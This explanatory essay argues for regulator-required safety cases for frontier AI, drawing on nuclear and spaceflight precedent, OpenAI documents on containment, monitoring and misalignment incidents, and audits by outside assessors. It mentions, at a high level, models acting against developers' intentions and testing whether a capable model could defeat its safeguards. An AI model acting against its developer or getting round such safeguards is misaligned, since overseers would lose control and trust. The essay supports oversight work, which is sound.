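A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British nuclear operators must produce one. According to the UK government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP*, applicants in the much younger spaceflight industry must also produce one to show that they have reduced risks as low as reasonably practicable. A regulator can therefore ask for safety cases before an industry matures.

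OpenAI is also working towards safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the measures OpenAI would have to justify in such a case. The company contains models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff use them, and guards against misuse and misalignment after release.

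OpenAI's September guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Elicitation is not one of the main headings, but it would matter to almost any safety case. A developer needs it to support a claim that its model cannot help a novice make a nerve agent. A developer that instead relies on safeguards to contain a capable model still needs elicitation to find out whether the model could defeat them.

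An inspector could check the case by picking one important claim and tracing it back through the test scores to the model version, the budget and the failed transcripts. A developer could make this tedious by hiring consultants to write hundreds of pages from a template. The UK government has complained that nuclear safety cases are "excessively detailed", and wants concise documents that companies themselves understand, instead of ones that consultants write "to tick boxes for regulators".

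Outside assessors could help by comparing the document with what the developer's staff did. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The assessors have a secure place to work on site, and the arrangements cover conflicts of interest, disputes and discussions with employees. A regulator would want similar access for assessors it had chosen, and would want their work to expressly include elicitation.

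The regulator could also limit the safety case's section on elicitation to a few pages. The developer would have to attach its registered plan, identify the assumption that mattered most and explain why it stopped testing when it did. An inspector could then choose a failed run at random and ask the staff who conducted it what they would have tried next.
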